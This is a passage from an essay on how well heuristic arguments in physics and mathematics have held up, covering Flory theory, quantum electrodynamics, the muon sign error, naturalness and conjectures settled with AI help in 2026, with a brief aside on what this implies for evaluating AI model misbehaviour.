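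The same reasoning succeeds for branched polymers, which are molecules that fork like trees. *Random Field Ising Model and Parisi-Sourlas Supersymmetry. Part II. Renormalization Group* (2020) reports that supersymmetry and dimensional reduction both work perfectly there. The argument's success on one problem was therefore a poor guide to whether it would succeed on a closely related one.

### Flory's nearly right exponent

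An argument can also give a good estimate from false assumptions. A long polymer chain in a suitable liquid swells because two of its links cannot be in the same place. Paul Flory estimated how the chain's width R grows with its number of links N by balancing two contributions to its free energy. The contribution from stretching is about R²/N, which assumes that the chain can pass through itself. The contribution from contacts between links is about N²/Rᵈ in d dimensions, which assumes that the links are scattered independently through the volume. Setting the two equal gives R proportional to N^ν, with ν = 3/(d + 2).

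| Dimensions | Flory's ν | Best current value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (exact) |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 (conjectured) |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.587597 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 (expected) |

The three-dimensional value comes from *Self-avoiding trails in two and three dimensions* (2026). Flory's exponent is only about 2% too high in three dimensions, but for a chain of a million links this makes the estimated width about 19% too large, other things being equal.

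Both free-energy estimates are too high. Real links avoid each other, so they make fewer contacts than independently scattered links would. The stretching term is also overestimated, and the two errors largely cancel when one solves for R. *Flory Exponents from a Self-Consistent Renormalization Group* notes that more careful approximations meant to improve on Flory's theory do worse. In *Flory theory revisited*, Orland derived the theory as the first step of a systematic expansion, but some of the later corrections grow without limit as the chain gets longer.

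The errors do not cancel for every quantity the theory predicts. *Computer simulations of randomly branching polymers* (2016) reports that Flory's approach gives about 0.54 for the exponent of one type of branching polymer, where the true value is 0.5, and is qualitatively wrong for some other quantities. Someone who had checked only ν for simple chains would have trusted the rest of the theory too much.

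### Which failures gave warning

Most of the failed arguments showed signs of trouble before anyone had a proof. The first spin glass solution had an impossible entropy, and Physics Today's *Parisi shares Nobel Prize for breakthroughs in understanding disordered systems* quotes Sherrington recalling that people asked, "What had we done wrong?" Landau's reasoning predicts magnetic order even in one dimension, although Ernst Ising had shown in the 1920s that the one-dimensional model has none. Dimensional reduction contradicted an earlier argument by two of the three physicists who proposed it.

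The negative entropy was the clearest of these signs because it proved the calculation contained a mistake. The conflict over the random-field model proved only that one of two arguments was wrong, and for nine years nobody could show which.

Some apparent signs of error were misleading. Loschmidt's objection was correct about specially prepared gases, but Boltzmann's equation holds for nearly all others. Parisi's half-replicas looked absurd, and some physicists distrusted his formula because it finds a minimum where they expected a maximum, but the formula was correct. In this small sample, an impossible result was a much better sign of error than a strange derivation.

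Flory's exponent was close to the true value, so it didn't reveal the errors in his argument. Those errors showed up when people calculated other quantities or tried to improve one part of the argument at a time.

An error in an estimate of how often an AI model misbehaves may be equally hard to detect from the estimate alone. A developer could learn more by using the explanation behind the estimate to calculate other quantities that tests can measure, just as the spin glass's calculated entropy revealed an error that had only a small effect on its calculated energy.

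## Quantum fields, strings and particle physics

Particle physicists can check their calculations against extremely precise experiments, but their main framework, quantum field theory, long had no rigorous definition in the cases that describe the real world. Its record shows how well heuristic arguments can do when experiments can correct them, and what happens when no such experiments are available.

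### Calculating without a foundation

A quantum field theory treats particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. Quantum mechanics began as a theory of particles, but, as Jaffe and Witten note in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, physicists already described much of nature with fields, such as electric and magnetic ones.

To make a prediction, physicists add up contributions from every way the fields could change over time. Nobody knew how to define this sum properly, and early attempts gave infinite answers. In the late 1940s physicists found a way around the problem, called renormalisation:

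1. Ignore everything that happens below some tiny distance, which makes the answers finite.
2. Choose the electron's mass and charge in the equations so that the calculated mass and charge match the measured ones.
3. Let the tiny distance shrink to zero. The infinities then cancel out of the other predictions.

Physicists calculate predictions in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, as a series in powers of α, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism. In 1952 Freeman Dyson gave a heuristic argument that this series diverges. If it converged, it would also give sensible answers for a slightly negative α. But like charges would then attract, and empty space could release unlimited energy by producing electrons in one place and their antiparticles in another. Dyson expected the terms to shrink at first and start growing after about the 137th.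 Physicists stop long before that and assume the omitted terms hardly matter.

### The electron's magnetic moment

An electron behaves like a tiny magnet. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation gives the magnet's strength as exactly 1 in standard units, and quantum electrodynamics adds small corrections. In 1948 Julian Schwinger calculated the largest correction, α/2π.

| Corrections included | Predicted strength |
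|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| α | 1.00116140973 |
| α and α² | 1.00115963743 |
| Up to α³ | 1.00115965223 |
| Up to α⁴ | 1.00115965218 |
| Measured value | 1.00115965218 |

The next correction combines 12,672 contributions and changes the result by less than one part in a trillion. Effects of heavier particles add a few parts in a trillion.

In 2023 Gerald Gabrielse's group published a measurement of the electron's magnetic moment, 1.00115965218059 Bohr magnetons, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. The theoretical prediction depends on the fine-structure constant α, which must be measured in a different experiment, and the two most precise measurements of α disagree. With either one, theory and experiment agree to 12 digits. They differ by a little over two standard errors with the α value from a Paris group, and by between three and four with the value from a Berkeley group. Dirac's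 equation gives the leading 1, so the corrections to it match to about nine digits.

Agreement with experiment was once misleading for the electron's magnetic moment. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll calculated an α² correction that was nine times too large. Their total of 1.0011454 agreed with a 1952 measurement of 1.001146. A better measurement in 1956 disagreed with their total, and the next year André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield each found the right correction. The early match was weak evidence because the measurement's uncertainty was about as large as the error in the calculation.

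### Yang–Mills theory exists

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a more complicated kind of field theory, which physicists later used to describe the strong force inside protons and neutrons. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, explains that the main difficulty is that gluons, which carry the strong force, have the charge that the force acts on, so they pull on each other. Photons, which carry the electromagnetic force, have no electric charge and barely affect each other.

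At very short distances the strong force is weak, and a series like the one for the electron works well. At the size of a proton the force is too strong for such a series, so physicists replace space and time with a grid of points and simulate the fields on a computer. These simulations reproduce the proton's mass to within a few percent. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), by the physicist 4 gravitons, says that the lack of a rigorous foundation rarely mattered, because physicists had well-tested approximations. It would matter if a result were disputed and someone wanted a proof to convince sceptics.

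A theory on a grid is well defined, but it may change character as the spacing shrinks to zero. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2019 that in one of the simplest field theories in four dimensions (three of space and one of time), the particles stop interacting in this limit. Many physicists suspect that quantum electrodynamics has the same problem. If so, their most accurate predictions come from a theory that cannot hold exactly at all distances. They expect Yang–Mills theory to avoid this problem because its force weakens at short distances.

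On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that it does. The result covers pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks, and comes with a version in Lean. OpenAI had asked David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances, to organise a check. His committee of five included Arthur Jaffe, who together with Frank Quinn had argued in 1993 that mathematics needs proof.

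The committee accepted the result in November, with reservations. The hard question, as in the Connes dispute, was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

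A theorem about existence could be too weak. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check that, in four dimensions, a field whose particles never interact satisfies a standard list of axioms. Proving only that some theory satisfies those axioms would therefore establish nothing about gluons.

According to 虎嗅网, physicists saw the proof as confirming what they had long assumed. The other half of the prize problem, proving that the theory has a mass gap, is still open. A mass gap means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. In simulations, this particle, a clump of gluons called a glueball, has nearly twice the mass of the proton. Antipov wrote on 1 December that nobody had proved the gap or won the million-dollar prize.

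OpenAI also announced results about the strong force with quarks and about the Standard Model, the theory that covers all known particles. On 25 November the committee released the rest of the material it held, but marked it as unassessed.

### Counting curves on the quintic

No experiment has confirmed string theory, which replaces point particles with tiny strings, but mathematicians can prove or refute some of its mathematical predictions. The most famous of these concerns the quintic threefold, a six-dimensional shape defined by an equation of degree 5. String theorists studied shapes like this as possible forms for the extra dimensions their theory requires.

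Geometers wanted to know how many curves of each degree lie on a typical quintic, counting only curves that polynomials in one variable can trace out. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had counted 2,875 lines (degree 1), and in 1986 Sheldon Katz counted 609,250 curves of degree 2. Curves of degree 3 were much harder to count.

Physicists had noticed that two different shapes can give the same string theory, a relation called mirror symmetry. In 1991 Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used it to replace a hard calculation on the quintic with a much easier one on its mirror. They obtained the series

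5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + ...

In their interpretation, each curve of degree d adds d³ to the coefficient of q^d and to the coefficients of q^(2d), q^(3d) and so on. The curve counts follow one at a time:

1. The coefficient of q gives 2,875 lines.
2. Subtracting 2,875 from the coefficient of q² and dividing by 2³ = 8 gives 609,250, which is Katz's number.
3. Subtracting 2,875 from the coefficient of q³ and dividing by 3³ = 27 gives 317,206,375 cubic curves.

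Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had meanwhile used a computer program to count the cubic curves by established methods and got 2,682,549,425. Many mathematicians trusted this number more, since the physicists had no proof. In July 1991 Ellingsrud and Strømme found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave 317,206,375.

The physicists already had good evidence for their number when the two numbers disagreed. Their method had reproduced both known counts, and dividing by d³ had given whole numbers for all ten degrees they listed. An arbitrary whole number has only a 1 in 27 chance of being divisible by 27 (d = 3) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being divisible by 1,000 (d = 10). The program came from a more rigorous tradition, but it could still contain a coding mistake.

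Alexander Givental published a proof of the physicists' formula in 1996, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau published another in 1997. The proofs show that the formula correctly gives a weighted count of curves, but they are not evidence that strings exist. The weighted count first differs from the plain number of curves at degree 10, where certain self-crossing curves of degree 5 contribute again, so the physicists' description of what the formula counts needed a correction.

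### The muon's wrong sign

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and unknown particles would affect its magnetic moment more than the electron's. In February 2001 an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found a value 2.6 standard errors above the prediction, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 100. Theorists quickly proposed new particles to explain it.

Part of the gap came from a sign error. One small contribution arises when photons interact through quarks and gluons, and in 2001 physicists could estimate it only with models. Two groups had done so, and both found it was negative, at about −8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. One group included Masashi Hayakawa and Toichiro Kinoshita, and the other consisted of Johan Bijnens, Elisabetta Pallante and Joaquim Prades.

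In November 2001 Marc Knecht and Andreas Nyffeler used a different method to calculate the largest part of the hadronic light-by-light contribution to the muon's anomalous magnetic moment. Their result was similar in size to the earlier ones but had the opposite sign. Hayakawa and Kinoshita then traced their own error to a sign convention in the algebra program they had used, and the other group that had published the wrong sign found a mistake in its own work. Correcting the sign raised the predicted value by about 17 × 10⁻¹⁰.

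| Date | Measured minus predicted, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | 43 ± 16 | 2.6 |
| After the sign correction | About 26 ± 16 | 1.6 |
| 2023, using the 2020 consensus prediction | 25 ± 5 | About 5 |
| 2025 | 4 ± 6 | 0.6 |

The gap became significant again as the experiments and calculations grew more precise, then almost vanished in 2025, when physicists changed how they calculated another, larger contribution involving quarks and gluons. They had previously calculated it from measurements of colliding electrons and positrons, but the 2025 prediction used simulations on a grid. The two methods disagree, and nobody has fully explained why.

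Two groups agreeing on a sign is much weaker evidence of correctness than two groups agreeing on a nine-digit number, because there is only one way to get a sign wrong, so separate mistakes will lead to the same answer. Sign errors are also easy to miss. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, none of which had Lean code.

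A recent test gives a rough idea of how often experts make mistakes in unpublished calculations. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 theoretical physics problems that would each take a leading expert about a day. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the physicists gave it their own solutions to the rest, it found subtle errors in several, and its score rose to 49 out of 50. Roughly a tenth of the experts' answers were therefore wrong. The rate for published papers may well be lower, since these were unpublished results on hard problems. But Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the wrong answers, now runs an old paper of his through the model every day and says it comments on nearly all of them.

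A shared assumption can also hide an error. Physicists had long assumed that a certain interaction among gluons never happens in the simplest approximation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that it can. The model proposed a formula for the interaction, another OpenAI model proved it, and the physicists involved checked it. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) notes that the interaction requires a special arrangement of the gluons' momenta, called half-collinear, which the usual argument had assumed was absent. This arrangement requires complex-valued momenta or a second time dimension, so ordinary collisions would not have exposed the mistake.

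### Naturalness

Naturalness is the expectation that the constants of nature are not finely tuned. If a measured quantity is the sum of two large, unrelated contributions, they could cancel to 30 digits, but this would be a remarkable accident. When such a quantity is small, physicists look for a symmetry that forces the cancellation, or for new particles that keep the contributions small. The reasoning resembles Gowers's no-coincidence principle, except that it concerns facts about the world that could perhaps have been different.

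The charm quark was its best success. Two kinds of neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, differ in mass by only 7 parts in 10¹⁵. A calculation using only the three quarks known in the 1960s gives a difference that grows with the square of Λ, the energy up to which the theory is assumed to hold. The result matches the measured difference only if Λ is about 2 GeV (a GeV is roughly the mass of a proton), so something new had to appear near that energy.

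In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed a fourth quark, charm, whose contribution would cancel most of the excess. In 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the kaon masses to estimate its mass at about 1.5 GeV. Their estimate proved close that November, when two laboratories announced a 3.1 GeV particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark. Much of the estimate's accuracy came from the specific theory that Gaillard and Lee used, since naturalness alone would have given only a rough energy.

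Physicists applied the same reasoning to the Higgs boson. The top quark contributes roughly 0.04 × Λ² to the square of the Higgs mass. That mass turned out to be 125 GeV, and the contribution equals its square when Λ is about 600 GeV. Many physicists therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find new particles below or around 1,000 GeV. The leading candidates were superpartners, which are heavier counterparts of the known particles and would cancel their large contributions.

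The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 but none of the expected superpartners. In simple models, its searches rule out the gluon's superpartner at masses up to more than 2,000 GeV. If nothing new appears below 10,000 GeV, the top quark's contribution to the square of the Higgs mass is about 250 times the observed value, so something else has to cancel all but one part in 250 of it. If nothing new appears until 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes as important as the other forces, the cancellation has to be accurate to one part in 10³².

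Defenders of naturalness reply that the argument never gave a sharp limit, and that a cancellation to one part in 250 is not absurd. They add that the new particles may not interact through the strong force, in which case the LHC would produce few of them. Some physicists instead suggest that the constants vary across a much larger universe and that we live in one of the rare regions that allow complex structures. Steven Weinberg used this idea in 1987 to argue that empty space might have a small energy, about a decade before astronomers found evidence of it. But if the same idea explains the Higgs mass, the expectation of new particles at the LHC was wrong.

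Critics such as Sabine Hossenfelder object that nobody knows how probable different values of the constants are, so calling a value unlikely has no clear meaning. Defenders answer that they do not need exact probabilities. In known physics, large-scale behaviour rarely depends on a delicate balance of small-scale details, and this rule gave the right answer for the charm quark.

The charm quark is a good reason to take naturalness seriously, but not a good enough reason to rely on it for the Higgs. Each reply would explain why the expected particles have not been found, but none has yet led physicists to discover what they overlooked. Physicists could find and correct the sign error in the muon calculation, but with naturalness they do not know whether they have overlooked a particle or made a bad assumption about probability.

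### What each prediction was checked against

| Prediction | Experiment | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Electron's magnetic moment | Agrees to 12 digits | None |
| Muon's magnetic moment | Agrees after large revisions | None |
| Charm quark at about 1.5 GeV | Confirmed | None |
| New particles near the Higgs mass | Not found | None |
| Cubic curves on the quintic | Does not apply | Proved |
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | Only indirect support | Proved |
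| Yang–Mills mass gap | Only indirect support, mainly from simulations | Open |
| Entropy of black holes | None | None |

The last row shows how physicists judge a claim when they have neither kind of check. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area, in suitable units. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the possible states of certain idealised black holes in string theory and got the same answer, including the factor of a quarter. The match is impressive because the two calculations are so different. But nobody has measured a black hole's entropy or has a rigorous theory from which to prove the formula.

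AI is likely to produce more claims of this kind. 虎嗅网 reports that researchers have used GPT-6 Astra to develop a proposal for quantum gravity that neither an experiment nor a proof checker can test. Physicists can still look for conflicts with other arguments, but dimensional reduction shows that a mistaken result can have extensive theoretical support.

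## Conjectures believed from patterns or failed searches

Mathematicians have also believed conjectures that no heuristic argument supported. They relied on a pattern in the cases they had checked, an analogy with a proved theorem, or the failure to find a counterexample. In 2026 AI settled several famous conjectures of this kind within a few months.

### Pólya's conjecture

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every x from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Up to 10, exactly half do (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8). According to *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*, Pólya checked the conjecture up to 1,500 and D. H. Lehmer checked it up to 600,000.

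The random walk model predicts that this conjecture is false, as it does for the Mertens conjecture. If a coin toss decided whether each number was of the even or odd kind, L(x) would be a random walk, which goes above zero infinitely often with probability 1.

The numerical evidence was still striking. A random walk that was at 0 when x = 2 would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying at or below 0 up to x = 600,000. Pólya's conjecture implied this result, so by his own rules for plausible reasoning, the evidence should have made the conjecture much more credible.

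That comparison leaves out a third possibility, that something pulls the walk downwards without keeping it below zero forever. *Fake Mu's* explains that L(x)/√x swings around −0.685 instead of around 0. The shift comes from the perfect squares, much like the biases in the prime races. Only an unusually large upward swing takes L(x) above zero, so the pattern lasted a long time. The random walk model correctly predicted that L(x) would eventually rise above zero, but it got the centre of the swings wrong.

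C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958 using waves built from the zeros of the zeta function, the same kind later used to refute the Mertens conjecture. He found that enough waves line up near x = 10³⁶¹ to prove that L(x) is positive infinitely often, but his proof did not identify any such x.

Lehman (1960), in *On Liouville's Function*, used the same waves to find a counterexample. Calculating L(x) for every x up to a billion would have taken at least 1,000 hours on his computer, while a single value near 900 million took about 16 minutes. He added up the waves from the first zeros for x between about 270,000 and 970 million and looked for high points. The seventh value he calculated around the most promising one, near 905 million, was positive, and he then showed that L(906,180,359) = 1. MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture* gives the smallest counterexample as 906,150,257, which Minoru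 Tanaka found in 1980.

Lehman's derivation relied on several unproved assumptions, including the Riemann hypothesis, but it led him to within about 0.2% of a counterexample. People who had checked cases one by one had learned only that the conjecture had not failed yet.

In 1846, Ernst Kummer calculated certain sums, one for each of 45 primes, and found that they fell into three ranges roughly in the ratio 3:2:1. The pattern faded as people added more primes. Nautilus' *A numerical mystery from the 19th century finally gets solved* describes the replacement Samuel Patterson proposed in 1978, which started from a random model. If the sums, suitably scaled, were random, N of them would typically add up to about √N. Patterson predicted a total of roughly N^(5/6), which is too large for chance but too small to preserve Kummer's ratios. Two mathematicians at Caltech proved his prediction in 2021,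 assuming a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that take n numbers and return n numbers, each a polynomial in the inputs. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches a small region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points very close together cannot land on the same point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, no two points land on the same point, however far apart, and another polynomial map undoes the first.

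On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample with n = 3. It sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R). With u short for 1 + xy, the three outputs are

P = u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows calculus can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it by computer within a day or so (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

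Accounts differ on what mathematicians had expected. The Chinese outlet 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026) says that proofs of many special cases had strengthened belief in the conjecture. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia from 2024, reports that the specialist Arno van den Essen knew of suspicions that it failed for large numbers of variables, but of no compelling evidence for them. There were also some warnings, since Sergey Pinchuk had refuted a related conjecture for real numbers in the 1990s, and by 2004 at least five published proofs of the original had turned out to be wrong.

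A simple count seems to support the conjecture. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao points out that a map of degree 7 in three variables could have a determinant of degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, its 1,329 other coefficients must all be zero, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. If the equations were unrelated, we would not expect a solution. (Tao's post gives 1,299 and 120, the second for only one polynomial, but the conclusion is the same.)

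However, the count was never good evidence, because the equations are far from independent. It applies equally to maps that obviously exist, such as the map that sends (x, y, z) to (x + y⁷, y, z), which also has degree 7 and whose determinant is 1.

Tao's post also explains where the counterexample comes from:

1. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic.
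2. If the two factors have no root in common, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly. One can therefore still tell which root belongs to the linear factor, and nearby pairs of factors never give the same cubic.
3. The pairs of factors form a space with too many dimensions. Restricting it to a well-chosen three-dimensional slice gives a space that polynomials can match exactly with ordinary three-dimensional space.

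Tao has no fully satisfying geometric reason for the third step. Still, most of what looked like a miracle had an explanation within days, as Gowers's no-coincidence principle would suggest. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extends another explanation, by David Speyer, to give counterexamples in every dimension above two. Neither Tao's argument nor Gao's settles the two-dimensional case.

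### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, in which the distance √65 occurs in 16 directions because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². If we choose a number that is a sum of two squares in many more ways, and rescale the grid so that the square root of that number becomes 1, we get n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the exponent always approaches 1 as n grows.

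An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Hacker News' *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, a repost of the company's announcement, says that a refinement by Will Sawin gives arrangements with at least n^1.014 pairs. Small examples could hardly have revealed this, because the extra factor n^0.014 is only about 25 even when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives several reasons why experts had widely believed the conjecture. Thomas Bloom thinks that Erdős grew more confident as decades passed without anyone finding a better arrangement than the grid. Gowers thought it likely that someone would eventually prove the conjecture, because Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved one of its consequences, a statement about how many different distances n points must have. He had thought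 about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

Sawin describes a calculation that was also misleading. The points of a grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Other number systems give similar arrangements, but using any single system and letting the number of points grow gives Erdős's bound again, so the calculation gives no reason to think that changing the system would help. OpenAI's model instead used larger and larger number systems while keeping the relevant primes fixed.

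The calculation was correct for the arrangements it covered, which did not include the ones that work. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from a family of number systems of limited size. He had considered letting the size grow but found this daunting because such constructions often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

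### Deliveries that cannot be split

The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture is about sending goods from one source through a network to several destinations. A plan is easier to find if it can split a delivery between routes. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999) proved in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem* that such a plan can be converted into one that sends each delivery along a single route, without overloading any link by more than the largest delivery. Goemans conjectured that this can be done without raising the total cost.

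People believed the conjecture mainly because it resembled the theorem. *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (Swamy, Traub and colleagues, October 2025) still described limited progress despite extensive work. It gives no random model or other estimate of how likely the conjecture was to be true.

In July 2026 Dmitry Rybin, who had spent weeks on the cost-preserving single-source unsplittable flow conjecture, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro to find a structured counterexample. Nikitas (2026) reports in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* that the model found one in about five and a half hours, with four prompts totalling fewer than 60 words. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample by computer in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*. Its network has only seven nodes, nine links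 and three deliveries.

Long searches for counterexamples failed for different reasons. Pólya's conjecture holds for the first 906 million numbers, so searches within that range could not have found one. The counterexamples to the Jacobian and Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjectures fit in a few lines, but people had missed them. A failed search is strong evidence only if the searchers looked where a counterexample was likely to be. Likewise, tests that find no dangerous behaviour in an AI model are strong evidence only if they cover the situations where such behaviour is likely.

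### Three conjectures that were true

The cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s is that, in any network of dots and lines where no line is the only link between two parts, one can choose loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. For the network formed by a cube's corners and edges, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, since each edge borders two faces. The same idea works for any such network that can be drawn on a flat page without crossings. The conjecture extends this to networks that cannot be drawn that way.

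OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved a 50-year-old conjecture in July 2026. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that mathematicians had already proved many special cases, and mentions no quantitative heuristic. People had the same kind of evidence for the Jacobian conjecture. The proof was short and combined known methods. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested to Howlett that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

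The local smoothing conjecture had a quantitative heuristic behind it. A wave can focus to a sharp point at one moment but cannot stay focused, so its average over a period of time is smoother than the wave at its sharpest. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured how much smoother. The heuristic divides a wave into many small packets that travel along narrow tubes. If N overlapping packets have unrelated phases, their combined height is about √N times the height of one packet, as in a random walk, instead of N times. Together with estimates of how much the tubes can overlap, this suggests the conjectured amount of smoothing.

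Specialists generally expected the local smoothing conjecture to be true, and Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved it for waves in two dimensions. OpenAI announced a general proof in October 2026, alongside its Yang–Mills result. Local smoothing implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have full dimension, even if its volume is zero. A counterexample to Kakeya would also have refuted local smoothing, so the human proof of the three-dimensional case in 2025 had already ruled out one way local smoothing could fail.

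VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. It implies that no fast general method can calculate the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. A 50 × 50 determinant takes about 40,000 multiplications. For a permanent of the same size, the best known general method takes more than 10¹⁵ steps. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026.

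Most complexity theorists already believed that the permanent is hard to calculate, largely because nobody had found a fast method. A counting argument also shows that most polynomials of comparable size are very hard to calculate, because there are too few short calculations to produce them all. But the same argument would suggest that the determinant is hard, which is false. The failed search was better evidence here than for the Jacobian conjecture because many people had wanted to find a fast method for the permanent, which would have given fast methods for a great many other problems.

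### How many conjectures turn out to be false

The database of problems posed by Erdős gives a broader tally. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 1,221 problems in it on 17 October 2026:

| Status | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved | 336 |
| Disproved | 139 |
| Otherwise solved | 101 |
| Open or unresolved | 645 |

Of the 475 Erdős problems that had been proved or disproved, 29% were disproved. Erdős asked many questions without a firm view of the answer, so this percentage doesn't measure how often his intuition was wrong. He offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, although he believed it was true.

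The disproved share also depends on which problems people can solve. Willems reports that the resolved share of the database rose from 35.5% to 47.2% since the first snapshot. If counterexamples are easier to find than proofs, false conjectures will be settled sooner, and the disproved share will be too high until more of the true ones are proved.

In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had solved nearly all of its most famous problems by finding examples or counterexamples. He did not think AI had a special talent for finding them. A language model can draw on a great deal of mathematics and make many failed attempts, which suits problems that can be solved by trying standard ideas until one works. People had also put less effort into looking for counterexamples. Bloom thinks most of the human work on the unit distance conjecture probably went into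 trying to prove it.

Gowers adds that not every such result overturned a belief. In August OpenAI constructed the first non-sofic group, a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. OpenAI called it a counterexample in its paper, but Gowers doubts that many experts, if any, strongly believed that none existed. OpenAI also proved that certain numbers in Ramsey theory, which studies unavoidable patterns, grow faster than exponentially. Many people had expected exponential growth, but Gowers, who had worked on the problem, had leaned weakly towards faster growth.

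After a run of refutations in the summer, the best-known results of the autumn were proofs, including those of local smoothing, VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis. The refutations may therefore have reflected what AI could do at that time more than how many conjectures are false. However, Computational Complexity's *Would Erdos have been happy with the resolution of the Erdos Unit* (2026) notes that people had recently disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about sums and products, without AI.

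### Patterns and mechanisms

| Conjecture | Main grounds for belief | Quantitative heuristic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya's | 600,000 checked cases | A random walk, which predicted failure | False |
| Jacobian | Special cases; no known counterexample | A count of equations, which fails for simple maps | False above two dimensions |
| Unit distance | No better arrangement; a related theorem | A calculation that covered only fixed number systems | False |
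| Dinitz–Garg–Goemans | A similar theorem without costs | None known | False |
| Cycle double cover | Special cases | None known | True |
| Local smoothing | Special cases; wave packets | Packets with unrelated phases | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | No fast method found | A count of polynomials, which fails for the determinant | True |

Of the six conjectures settled in 2026, only local smoothing, which turned out to be true, had a heuristic argument that described how the objects behave and led to a specific number. The other five rested mainly on special cases, analogies and failed searches, and three of them were false. Random models also correctly predicted whether Pólya's conjecture, the Mertens conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are true.

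This is only modest support for the idea that a heuristic argument with a mechanism is better evidence than a bare pattern. One success in the 2026 sample is too few to estimate a success rate. The conjectures are famous, and it is easier to judge a heuristic sound once the answer is known. The local-global conjecture for circle packings had a good random model and was still false. Conjectures with the best heuristics may also be missing from the sample because they are hard to prove. Gowers notes, for instance, that the random model behind Goldbach's conjecture would be of limited help in proving it.

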